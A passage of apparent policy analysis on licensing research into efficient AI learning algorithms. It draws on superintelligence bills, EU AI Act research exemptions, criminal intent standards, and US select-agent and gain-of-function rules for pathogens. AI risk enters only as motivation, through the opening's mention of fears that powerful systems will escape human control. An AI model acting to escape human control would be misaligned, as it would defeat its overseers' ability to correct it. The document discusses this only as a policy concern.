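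In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links both this bill and the American one to the fear that powerful systems will escape human control. The British bill is meant to prevent superintelligence abroad as well as at home. However, it is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that these rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them.

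### The European exemption for research

The EU's AI Act exempts most research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it is released on the market or put into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. According to the Act's preamble, these exclusions are meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

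A university group that builds a brain-like learner only to study it can rely on the first of the two exemptions. A company that intends to sell the result can rely only on the second, and only until it releases something. Both could publish a description of the algorithm, since a paper about how to train models is not a model.

If the group released a trained model, the Act might begin to apply. The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, and Byrnes's hypothetical run would use a fifth of that. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP. This is a sensible safeguard against efficient algorithms, but officials would normally use it after release, when others may already have copied the model.

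Repealing the exemptions would not be enough to create a research licence. The Act's duties apply to products and models, so lawmakers would have to define when an experiment requires a licence. They would also have to reconcile this requirement with Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects scientific research from constraint.

### Defining the offence by intent

The law could also define restricted research by what the researcher is trying to achieve instead of by the technique, an approach prompted by a question on the internet forum LessWrong, *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person.) Such a law would not cover an engineer who made a medical image classifier more efficient. American drug law already works like this in part. Many chemicals have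 both innocent and criminal uses, and possessing one on the official list becomes a crime if the owner intends to make an illegal drug with it.

Suppose a neuroscientist simulates how the cortex learns, and her grant application is about epilepsy. The learning rule in her simulation would also train a very capable AI if somebody ran it for long enough. Whether she has committed an offence depends on the state of mind the law requires. The table uses the four levels in the Model Penal Code, an influential American guide to drafting criminal law.

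| State of mind | What a prosecutor must prove | Result for the neuroscientist |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wanted to create AGI | Innocent, if her stated aim is genuine |
| Knowledge | She was practically certain that her work would create it | Almost certainly innocent, because nobody can be so sure |
| Recklessness | She consciously ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Depends on what she had read and been told |
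| Negligence | A reasonable researcher would have noticed the risk | Depends on what experts in her field believe |

A rule based on purpose is the fairest to the neuroscientist and the easiest to evade. Somebody who wanted to build AGI could copy her grant application and run the same simulation, so investigators would have to look for differences in how the two worked. A neuroscientist would normally compare her model with recordings from real neurons, whereas someone building AGI would care more about its scores on reasoning tests. Private messages, job advertisements and spending on chips could also help, but investigators would need a reason to suspect somebody before they looked.

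Such a rule would work better against companies than against individuals with gaming graphics cards, who don't have to persuade anyone to fund or join them. A start-up has to tell investors and recruits what it is trying to build, and raising hundreds of millions of dollars for a secret purpose is difficult.

A recklessness standard, which the Sanders–Casar bill uses, would cover more people, but it would also make a researcher who has read Byrnes and worries about his argument easier to convict than one who has never heard of him. Scientists might respond by avoiding the safety literature, or at least by not discussing it in writing.

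The neuroscientist might also learn much more about the risk during her work, if her simulation began solving problems she had never trained it on. A law based on purpose would still let her publish, as long as her only purpose was epilepsy research. To prevent that, lawmakers would need a separate duty to stop and report unexpected results that applied regardless of intent.

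## Registration of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

An American laboratory that wants to keep live anthrax bacteria must register with the federal government, whatever it plans to do with them. Anthrax is a "select agent", which means it is on an official list of pathogens and toxins that laboratories must register to possess. Because the requirement depends on possession, officials can enforce it without proving what a scientist intended.

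### How the rules developed

In May 1995 an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a collection that supplies microbes to laboratories. He had trained in microbiology and had links to Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. He had faxed the supplier a false letterhead for a laboratory that was really his house. Staff became suspicious when he called to complain about the slow delivery, and police later found the unopened vials in the glove compartment of his car. No law forbade him to own plague bacteria, so his guilty plea was for wire fraud.

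*Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes this case and the rules that followed. Stephen Morse, of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), co-chaired the committee that devised the framework for the rules. The first version took effect in April 1997 and applied only to organisations that sent or received a listed agent. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain in the letters, but the answer was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had only kept an old sample had never had to register. A register of new chip sales would likewise miss chips that people already owned. In 2001 and 2002 Congress passed laws that also covered possession, introduced checks on individuals and gave officials the power to inspect.

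### What a laboratory has to do

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the scheme, called the Federal Select Agent Program. Scientists can check whether it applies to them by looking at the list of agents, which had 42 entries at first and 65 by 2015. When officials choose agents that threaten people, they consider how badly an agent harms them, how easily it spreads and whether treatments exist. They must review the list at least every two years. They added the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus in 2005 and the SARS coronavirus in 2013. The most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, require stricter security. A scientist with a weakened strain can ask the programme to exclude it, and the programme publishes any exclusion it grants so that others can rely on it.

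The laboratory then fills in a form that describes its facilities, the agents it wants, the people who will have access and the work they will do. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years. Approval can be slow. One of the seven applications that officials approved in 2024 dated from 2019.

The certificate covers only what is on the form. A laboratory that wants to add a room, an agent or a new line of research must request an amendment. Officials approved 960 amendments in 2024, of which 126 added a research objective and 551 modified an existing one or its attachments. The scheme is therefore closer to a research licence than the word "registration" suggests, although officials mostly ask whether the work will be safe and secure.

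Everyone with access must also pass an FBI check of electronic records. The law excludes people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, users of illegal drugs and several other groups. At the end of 2024 the programme had 8,902 approved people, and it had turned down 18 during the year. The FBI looks for reasons to distrust someone and doesn't test their competence. Germany has a different tradition. According to Morse, a law of 1900 required scientists who wanted to work with dangerous pathogens to have a suitable education and a state licence.

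Each organisation names a responsible official, who deals with the government on its behalf and makes sure it follows the rules. The official must pass the same FBI check. For Tier 1 agents, the official or a deputy decides who may enter the laboratory outside working hours.

Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, when 230 organisations were registered. Some visits are unannounced. An organisation with serious failings must correct them within 30 days or agree a longer plan, or it risks losing its registration. A laboratory needs permission before sending an agent to another laboratory, and the recipient must be registered. The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024.

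Anyone who possesses a biological agent without a peaceful justification can go to prison for up to ten years. Lesser violations can lead to fines. The reference article *Select Agent Program* cites testimony from July 2015 that the health department's inspector general had received 68 referrals since 2002, found violations in 30 and collected about $2.4 million. Enforcement has recently been light. In 2024 the programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations, referred one organisation for possible fines and notified the FBI of 14 matters.

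Laboratories must report every theft, loss and release. A release includes any accident that exposes a worker, such as a needle injury or a bite from an infected animal. In 2024 laboratories reported no thefts, 9 losses and 273 releases, and none of the releases made anybody ill. One laboratory found its missing material, and the programme attributed the other eight losses to poor record-keeping. Unregistered laboratories, which may find a select agent when they test a patient's sample, made 190 of the 273 release reports.

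These figures include only what people reported. In 2004 two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories found that 323 of the 817 facilities the CDC expected to register had done so, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Twenty Years After the Patriot Act, What Is the Future of Biosecurity?* Some institutions gave up the research because they would have had to pay for the security themselves. The CDC's estimate may also have been too high. But the number of registrations cannot show how many laboratories destroyed their samples and how many kept them without reporting them. The number of registered facilities has fallen from more than 400 in 2012 to 230.

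### What happened to the research

In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the best-known attempt to measure the effects of the laws. They collected the scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws, left out review articles and others that the rules would not affect, and counted papers, authors and collaborations. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes infections in hospitals but is not on the list. They also compared the number of papers with the amount of American research funding. Morse reports these figures:

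| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Research on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. After dividing by that increase, the rise in the cost of research is 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reports that the figures for the unregulated bacterium stayed the same, but it gives no numbers, so Morse's account, which is more detailed, is probably more reliable.

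Other predicted harms did not appear. The number of authors and the number of papers per year both rose, and new scientists entered the field. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) adds that American scientists did not leave en masse and that the work did not become concentrated in a few "gatekeeper" institutions. More organisations took part, and the US Army collaborated more. However, authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*.

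After the registration rules took effect, joint papers between American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola but declined for anthrax. The decline was only in research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, which is odd if the rules caused it, since such work would mostly not need registration.

The study cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of a surge in funding. The anthrax letters led the government to pass the laws and to spend far more on defence against biological weapons at about the same time. If a university received $10 million in 2003 to build a secure laboratory and train staff, the papers might not appear for years, and the number of papers per million dollars would drop even without new rules. *Klebsiella* is a poor control because it did not attract the same sudden investment. Morse also points out that the study does not account for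 the kind of research scientists were doing, or for the rising cost of laboratory animals and of experiments at high containment.

Interviews suggest that the rules caused at least part of the increase. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that some scientists told Casman their work took twice as long because of the paperwork. They had to record exact volumes even when they moved bacteria between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that getting access to a high-containment laboratory had taken her about a month in 1998 but took new staff six to nine months by 2010. The Army has additional rules, so her experience may not be typical. Even if doubling the time doubled the cost, most of the anthrax increase would remain unexplained.

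Most scientists did not want to abolish the scheme. In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate select agents.

For AI, the growth in authors is reassuring if a register is meant to make research safer without stopping it. It is discouraging if the register is meant to slow the search for efficient algorithms, because generous funding apparently more than made up for the burden. Private investors could also offset the burden on registered AI laboratories.

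In *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) report another possible drawback of the rules. People who had to follow them said in interviews that trained scientists might move abroad, but the researchers did not measure how often this had happened. They also found that some scientists switched to unregulated work to avoid delays. An AI researcher could make that switch more easily than a microbiologist, by using the same algorithm for a different application.

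### The Butler and Ivins cases

On 13 January 2003 Thomas Butler, the chief of infectious diseases at Texas Tech University's medical school, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. The FBI arrived within hours. PSU Vanguard, a student newspaper, put the number of investigators at 60, including local police. Under questioning, Butler said that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but he testified at his trial that he did not clearly remember doing so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctor Is Sentenced Over Bioterror Scare*.

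The investigation soon went beyond the missing vials. The Fifth Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Thomas Campbell Butler, MD* (2005), recounts that Butler had brought plague cultures back from Tanzania in 2002 and had held private contracts with drug companies without his university's knowledge. The university had written to him about an investigation into those contracts four days before he reported the vials missing. Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences. The jury convicted him of 47, but 44 of these were theft and fraud offences connected with his contracts.

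Butler's three plague convictions all concerned a parcel he had sent to Tanzania. He had exported the bacteria without a licence, broken the rules on transporting hazardous materials and described the contents as "laboratory materials". The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of illegally bringing the cultures into the United States. He received two years in prison, which *Butler Gambles on Appeal* (Malakoff, 2004) reports the judge had reduced from a possible nine. The appeal court upheld the convictions.

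The case is an imperfect test of registration, because the old rules, which covered only transfers, stayed in force until three weeks after Butler's report. It does show how much it helps investigators when samples can be counted. Thirty vials that should have been in the laboratory were not there, and that discrepancy was enough to start a search. But the FBI learned of the discrepancy from Butler. Other scientists could easily have concluded that it was safer to say nothing. Paul Keim, a geneticist who advised the government on the anthrax letters, said the case had made researchers worry about prosecution whenever they did something in the laboratory.

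A smaller case had similar effects. Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, kept two vials of anthrax-infected animal tissue after his professor told him to clear out a freezer. Visiting FBI agents found them, and in July 2002 prosecutors charged him with possessing a select agent without justification. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2003) reports that many scientists thought he had done nothing wrong, and that some had moved to other research because they feared the penalties.

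Bruce Ivins had worked for 30 years at the US Army's main laboratory for biological weapons defence when the FBI identified him, in 2008, as the person who had posted the anthrax letters. He died that year before standing trial, so no court tested the FBI's evidence.

If the FBI was right, the attacker's job gave him access, so he did not need to break in or deceive a supplier. The check on individuals did not exist in 2001, but it would not stop a trusted employee with a clean record. Counting vials might not expose such a person either, because bacteria multiply. Someone could remove a trace too small to notice and grow more elsewhere without changing the number of vials.

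The government responded with extra rules for Tier 1 agents. Employers must assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing them afterwards. Staff receive an annual briefing on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour by colleagues. AI companies could adopt similar measures against employees who might leak an algorithm, but a researcher who works alone has nobody to assess her.

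Routine inspections did not uncover any of these cases. A supplier became suspicious of Harris, Butler reported himself, visiting agents noticed Foral's vials, and the FBI began looking for the anthrax attacker only after the attacks. Berger and colleagues describe another case, at Texas A&M University, which was discovered because a researcher without approval caught brucellosis from contaminated equipment in a select agent laboratory. Inspections may still have prevented other breaches by making laboratories more careful.

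### What inspectors could count in AI

The scheme can work because a pathogen is a physical thing. A scientist can tell before starting an experiment whether the pathogen is on the list. A sample stays in a particular freezer, which an inspector can open, and anyone who wants a sample from another laboratory has to arrange a delivery.

Even so, registration does not fully control access to these pathogens. Morse notes that many select agents occur naturally in the United States, where someone with some microbiological training could isolate them. Registration therefore does more to control smallpox, which no longer circulates, than anthrax. It would likewise do less to control a new learning algorithm if other researchers could find the algorithm independently.

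The rules also become weaker as they move from organisms toward information. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that the list includes DNA and RNA that can produce an infectious virus, but only as whole genomes, not as shorter dangerous sequences. The list applies to the molecules themselves, so a computer file containing the smallpox genome, which is information like an algorithm, does not need registration.

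In AI, the closest equivalent to a freezer of pathogen samples is a cluster of chips. Its owner could register the building, the chips, the people with access and the planned research, and apply for an amendment before changing the plan. Inspectors could count the chips and check that the research matches its description. This is practical for large data centres and would give officials some knowledge of new algorithms. But the chips are only equipment, like a microbiologist's incubator, and most of them would have nothing to do with dangerous research. If the algorithm needed only eight chips or a gaming card, officials would have to register a vast number of harmless machines. The select agent programme carries out nearly one inspection per organisation each year. At that rate, inspecting 20,000 small clusters would take about 17,000 visits a year.

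An algorithm's code is roughly comparable to a pathogen sample. A regulator could list a banned program by its digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the contents of the file, and search registered computers for it. But changing a single character would change the fingerprint, and a competent programmer could rewrite the algorithm in another language. A thief who copied the code would also leave the original in place, so the laboratory would have nothing missing to report, as it would if a vial were stolen. Officials could also list only the algorithms they already knew about.

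Papers are easy to count, but they normally appear after the discovery, when registration can no longer prevent it. A register of AI papers would also have to restrict what people may say. This raises much harder legal questions than the select agent programme does, since that programme does not require permission to read or write about anthrax.

A test result may be the most useful of the four. Hospital laboratories sometimes find a select agent in a patient's sample without looking for one. They do not need to register in advance, but they must report the finding and either register or get rid of the sample. The programme processed 1,484 reports of select agents found in diagnosis and similar testing in 2024, about a quarter of them from unregistered laboratories. An equivalent rule for AI could apply to anyone whose system reached a set score on a standard test of general ability after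 training with less than a set amount of compute. They would have to report the result and secure the code, but would not have to predict where their experiment would lead. A court could check both the score and the amount of compute used.

People could avoid the duty by not running the test, so the rule would mainly help with researchers willing to cooperate. It might also come too late, because Byrnes expects the early results to look unimpressive. Researchers also could not get rid of a discovery the way a hospital can destroy a sample, because they would still know how the algorithm works. Lawmakers would at least need to protect people who reported promptly, since Butler's prosecution began with his own report.

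## Defining experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous

A register of dangerous pathogens does not cover experiments that turn a mild organism into a dangerous one. In 2001 Australian scientists added a gene to mousepox, hoping to make a contraceptive for pest control. The modified virus killed even vaccinated mice. According to *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, such work raised fears that terrorists could alter smallpox in the same way. But mousepox was not a select agent, and the scientists had not set out to make a deadlier virus.

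American officials have since tried to define risky research by what an experiment does. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is harmless, so officials need to describe the dangerous part in words that a scientist can apply before starting an experiment, and they have changed that description repeatedly.

| Policy | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 (advice only) | Seven kinds of experiment, with any microbe | University biosafety committees at first |
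| Dual-use policy, 2012, extended in 2014 | Work with one of 15 agents that might have one of seven effects | Funding agencies, later joined by university committees |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible | The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and other funding agencies |
| Review framework, 2017 | Work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen | The funding agency refers a project and a health department panel reviews it |
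| Combined policy, 2024 | A longer list of agents combined with listed effects, plus a category for pandemic pathogens | Universities and funding agencies, with a department panel for the pandemic category |
| Executive order, 2025 | Research that could make an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible | Funding agencies, under White House guidance |
| Policy of July 2026 | Seven effects, with any biological agent, if serious harm to society could follow | The scientist, a university committee, the funding agency and one government review body |

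### The 15 agents

The Fink report is named after Gerald Fink, the geneticist who chaired the National Research Council committee that wrote it. It listed seven kinds of experiment, including ones that would make a vaccine ineffective, help a microbe spread or let it infect new species. Reviewers using these categories might have stopped the mousepox work, but only if someone had predicted the result.

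The 2012 policy made review a condition of federal funding. It followed a dispute over whether journals should publish experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The policy applied to only 15 agents, including the Ebola virus and the plague bacterium. If an experiment used one of these agents, reviewers asked whether it might have one of seven effects, most of them similar to Fink's. They then asked whether the experiment was "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm.

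NIH officials told GAO that NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024. These met the first part of the trigger, but reviewers did not necessarily consider them all dangerous. Scientists could check the list quickly, but it did not include mousepox or even the SARS coronavirus.

### The pause and the 2017 framework

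In October 2014 the U.S. government stopped funding new gain-of-function studies of three kinds of virus. According to CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*, the definition covered research that made these viruses more harmful or helped them spread between mammals through respiratory droplets.

An NIH committee decided which projects met the definition. One difficult case involved EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit whose Chinese collaborators had built hybrids of SARS-like bat viruses. In 2016 EcoHealth proposed to test how well the hybrids infected cells and animals, and NIH managers referred the plan to the committee. The committee approved the experiments despite concerns, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. The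 committee had to decide whether to allow the tests, but without them nobody could be sure whether a new hybrid would be more harmful than its parents.

The framework that replaced the pause in 2017 explicitly relied on prediction. It required special review of a project if scientists could reasonably anticipate that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This was a pathogen already likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness and death, which someone had made more transmissible or virulent. By July 2025 NIH had referred only four projects to the health department's panel. Researchers modified three, and the department did not fund the fourth.

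Critics thought this was far too few. In an earlier report, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, GAO recommended in 2023 that the department write down a standard for "reasonably anticipated". According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, the GAO official responsible said, when the total was still three, that without a consistent definition nobody could be sure the panel was seeing every relevant project. The department had not carried out the recommendation by December 2025.

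At least some of the cases may be missing because NIH's infectious disease institute lets applicants change a proposal, or remove the part that needs special review, instead of sending it to the panel. The rule may therefore have prevented risky experiments that were never counted as referrals.

A better reading of "reasonably anticipated" would not have closed every gap in the framework. It covered only pathogens likely to cause serious illness and death. Government advisers proposed dropping the requirement for a high fatality rate because Covid had devastated the world despite killing only a small share of the people it infects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). The framework also exempted privately funded work. In 2022, when Boston University scientists faced criticism for experiments with modified coronaviruses, university officials replied that the government had not funded the study (Harvard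 T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*).

Opponents of stricter rules could point out that the danger was largely hypothetical. None of the sources GAO reviewed identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from this kind of research, although some described it as a possible origin of Covid. The benefits were also uncertain. Four of eight experts GAO interviewed thought the research had helped to produce vaccines and treatments, and the other four disagreed.

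### A policy that lasted a day

The 2024 policy combined the two approaches. Category 1 covered dual-use research on an expanded list of agents, and Category 2 covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need review but that the rules were narrower than a proposal that had worried many scientists.

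Both sides of the debate mostly approved of the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls, gave it an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). His main complaint was that the public would learn too little about the projects under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist who worried about obstructing useful research, said the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

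The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research" the day before, so officials had little chance to interpret the policy. In June, NIH told scientists in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it was terminating or suspending projects under the order. NIH also said that the order's definitions superseded its implementation of the 2024 policy.

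The definition in NIH's notice, which the University of Maine quotes, covers scientific research on pathogens and toxins "with the potential to cause disease" by making them more harmful or easier to transmit. It is unclear from the grammar whether the research or the agent must have this potential, and no list of agents limits the definition's scope.

NIH staff disagreed about how to apply the definition. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at the infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged safe. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, told them to submit the full list because the order required a pause for any project that might be covered.

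About half of the 40 projects that NIH paused concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in Science. Scientists do not usually consider tuberculosis a likely cause of a pandemic, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Other paused projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, objected that nobody can study a pathogen without working on it. NIH replied that the pause was temporary and that the order required it.

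Reason (2025) reported the opposite complaint, that the order's deadlines for new restrictions had passed without a policy and that NIH still appeared to be funding risky work on viruses.

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It keeps the seven effects from 2012 almost unchanged but applies them to any biological agent. Federal agencies may not fund a project that seeks one of these effects, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it, if the result could seriously harm society. If a project only "could potentially" have such an effect, agencies may fund it after a review.

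Under the policy, an experiment has the "potential" for an outcome if scientists with relevant expertise would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy doesn't give a percentage for this or for "substantial risk", so a scientist who estimates a 10 per cent chance that a virus will become more transmissible cannot tell from the text whether the experiment is forbidden or only needs review.

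The scientist must certify in writing whether a proposal falls under either definition. If it might, a university committee of at least five people weighs the risks and benefits. A single review body for the whole government then advises the funding agency, if possible within 90 days. This body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their research is not covered. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, argued that agencies would no longer be judging their own work.

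ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, defends the policy as "a single, clear standard" replacing several subjective ones. But Lipsitch said officials could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall's objection, that researchers often do experiments because they cannot predict what they will show, applies to any rule based on expected results.

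CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology complained that the categories were broad enough to obstruct the response to future outbreaks. The government responds that the policy permits the development of essential medical products and directs reviewers to weigh medical benefits against harms, but that may not reassure scientists whose work is several steps from a product.

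The funding ban has gaps. It does not apply to private money, although universities that receive federal funds must report privately funded work that meets the definitions. Purely computational research also remains legal unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Somebody could use software to design a more dangerous virus, and the ban would apply only when a federally funded scientist planned to make it.

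The review body was due in October 2026, and guidance from the funding agencies was due in November. Under NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the flagged projects remain paused until NIH sets its own requirements, so some scientists had been waiting more than a year by then.

### Proxies in law

These policies illustrate a general problem that the Institute for Law & AI calls "governance misspecification". Lawmakers often have a purpose that is hard to enforce directly, such as preventing a pandemic, so they write a rule about something easier to observe, such as whether a laboratory uses a listed virus. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls this substitute a proxy. A rule is overinclusive if it covers conduct that does not matter to its purpose and underinclusive if it leaves out conduct that does.

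A rule that is easy to apply can be worth having even if it sometimes gives the wrong result. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour punishes some safe drivers and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it much more consistently than an instruction to drive safely. The 15-agent list had the same advantage. The description of harmful effects that replaced it covered more of the dangerous experiments, but also covered tuberculosis research.

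A definition can also be wrong from the start. In 2011 Nevada passed a law on driverless cars that defined an autonomous vehicle as one using AI, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without a person's active intervention. Commentators noticed that this definition covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace the law. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was too narrow. Congress expected people to copy music on digital tape recorders and excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. A court ruled that the Act did not apply to an early MP3 player, which made the law obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it.

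Numerical limits are more precise, but they go out of date. In 1991 American export rules treated a computer as a supercomputer if it could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. As ordinary computers improved, officials raised the limit repeatedly, reaching 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link many permitted computers into a cluster more powerful than most supercomputers, yet the government kept using this measure until 2006.

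The Institute for Law & AI expects compute thresholds for AI to run into similar problems. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. Lawmakers who regulated the algorithms themselves would still need a proxy for a dangerous algorithm.

### Three definitions for learning algorithms

The pathogen policies suggest three ways to draft the trigger for a research licence:

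- By topic: anyone who researches the design or training of general-purpose AI must hold a licence.
- By measured gain: anyone whose algorithm reaches a reference score with a tenth or less of the reference compute must obtain a licence before continuing or publishing the work.
- By foreseeable result: anyone must obtain a licence before starting work that experts would expect, with a non-trivial likelihood, to greatly reduce the compute needed for general AI.

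Suppose the regulator wants to review only work that brings general AI much closer. The first test case is *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the Google paper that introduced the transformer, which the regulator would have wanted to review. The second is a small improvement to an optimiser, the part of a learning algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters. The improvement saves 10 per cent of training compute, and the regulator should ignore it. The third is a computational model of the cortex. If Steven Byrnes is right that the cortex runs a very efficient general learning algorithm, an accurate model of it could be more important than the transformer.

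| Definition | Transformer paper | Optimiser improvement | Cortex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Missed, because the paper is about translation | False alarm if the work is for a chatbot | Missed, because it is neuroscience |
| Measured gain | Covered or missed, depending on the comparison | Correctly ignored at first | Missed until it can take the test |
| Foreseeable result | Probably missed | Correctly ignored | Missed unless the experts agree with Byrnes |

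**Topic.** The transformer paper presented a better way to translate English into German and French, so a licensing officer in 2017 would probably have classed it as an application. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute exempts applications that do not advance general abilities. Under a rule based on topic, an engineer who tests the optimiser on a chatbot needs a licence, while a student who tests identical code on X-ray images does not, although anyone could later use the student's version to train a chatbot.

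The regulator could widen the topic to all methods for learning from sequences, which would cover the transformer but also research on speech recognition, weather and proteins. Adding "brain-inspired learning" would cover the cortex model, along with a lot of ordinary neuroscience. The 2025 order came to affect tuberculosis research in the same way. If Byrnes is wrong about the cortex, all of those neuroscience projects would be false alarms.

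**Measured gain.** This definition looks more objective, since the licence applies whenever the efficiency gain, g, is at least 10. But someone must choose the reference algorithm. On the English–German test, the smaller transformer took about 3.3 × 10^18 operations to train. The best earlier single model had taken about 2 × 10^19 and the best combination of several models about 7.7 × 10^19:

2 × 10^19 ÷ (3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 6

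7.7 × 10^19 ÷ (3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 23

The transformer scored higher than both, so these figures somewhat understate its advantage. Even so, it needs a licence under only one of the two comparisons. The estimated 7.2-fold gain in language models would also fall below the threshold. The size of the test also matters because some methods help mainly in large runs.

The regulator must also decide whether to update the reference algorithm over time. If it compares each new algorithm with the latest one, and each optimiser improvement saves 10 per cent of compute, no single improvement will reach the threshold, though 22 of them together cut compute tenfold. If it keeps the original reference, ordinary algorithms will pass the threshold after about two years at the threefold annual progress that Scher and colleagues assume. Every competent engineer would then need a licence, and the regulator would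 have to keep revising the threshold, as happened with supercomputers.

Measurement mostly comes too late for the cortex model, because tests designed for language models cannot be run on a simulation of a few thousand neurons, so its g cannot be calculated. A test of how quickly small systems learn new puzzles might be more informative, but nobody has shown that success on toy puzzles predicts general ability.

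The foreseeable-result version follows the 2026 pathogen policy most closely. It handles the optimiser well, since few experts would expect a 10 per cent saving to transform AI. The transformer is a harder case. "Attention Is All You Need" included plans to extend it to images, audio and video, so its inventors knew it might be useful beyond translation, but predicting chatbots that could write software would have required much more foresight. A prosecutor in 2026 could still quote the sentence about images to make the result sound obvious.

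The outcome for the cortex model depends on who sits on the panel. Byrnes would expect an accurate model to matter enormously, but a panel of language-model engineers or neuroscientists might judge that technically possible but highly unlikely, and the pathogen policy excludes effects in that category. Likelihood and seriousness of harm are separate tests under that policy, so a very serious harm doesn't lower the likelihood required. A regulator who believed that an algorithm could cause human extinction might want to review a project with a 1 per cent chance of finding it, but researchers could hardly distinguish such a project from one with a 0.01 per cent chance.

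### Combining the definitions

Lawmakers could require a licence only when two definitions apply, just as the 2012 policy covered only research that involved both a listed agent and a listed effect. That would reduce false alarms, but none of the three definitions reliably covers the transformer or the cortex model, so a rule that required two would miss such work even more often. Requiring a licence when any one definition applies would cover more of the important work, but also far more of the other research.

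There could be many false alarms because important discoveries are rare. Suppose researchers propose 10,000 projects a year, ten of which matter, and the rule flags eight of those ten. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, reviewers will have to find the eight important projects among about 500 harmless ones, more than 60 for each important one. The health department's panel received four projects in more than seven years, so its experience offers little guidance on reviewing hundreds.

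The Institute for Law & AI recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether its proxy still serves that purpose, and letting officials update it quickly. A stated purpose could help a court excuse the student who improved an optimiser for X-ray images. It would be less useful to a scientist who wants to know before starting a project whether it could lead to prison. Officials could quickly extend the rule to the transformer once its importance was clear, but the paper describing it would already be public.

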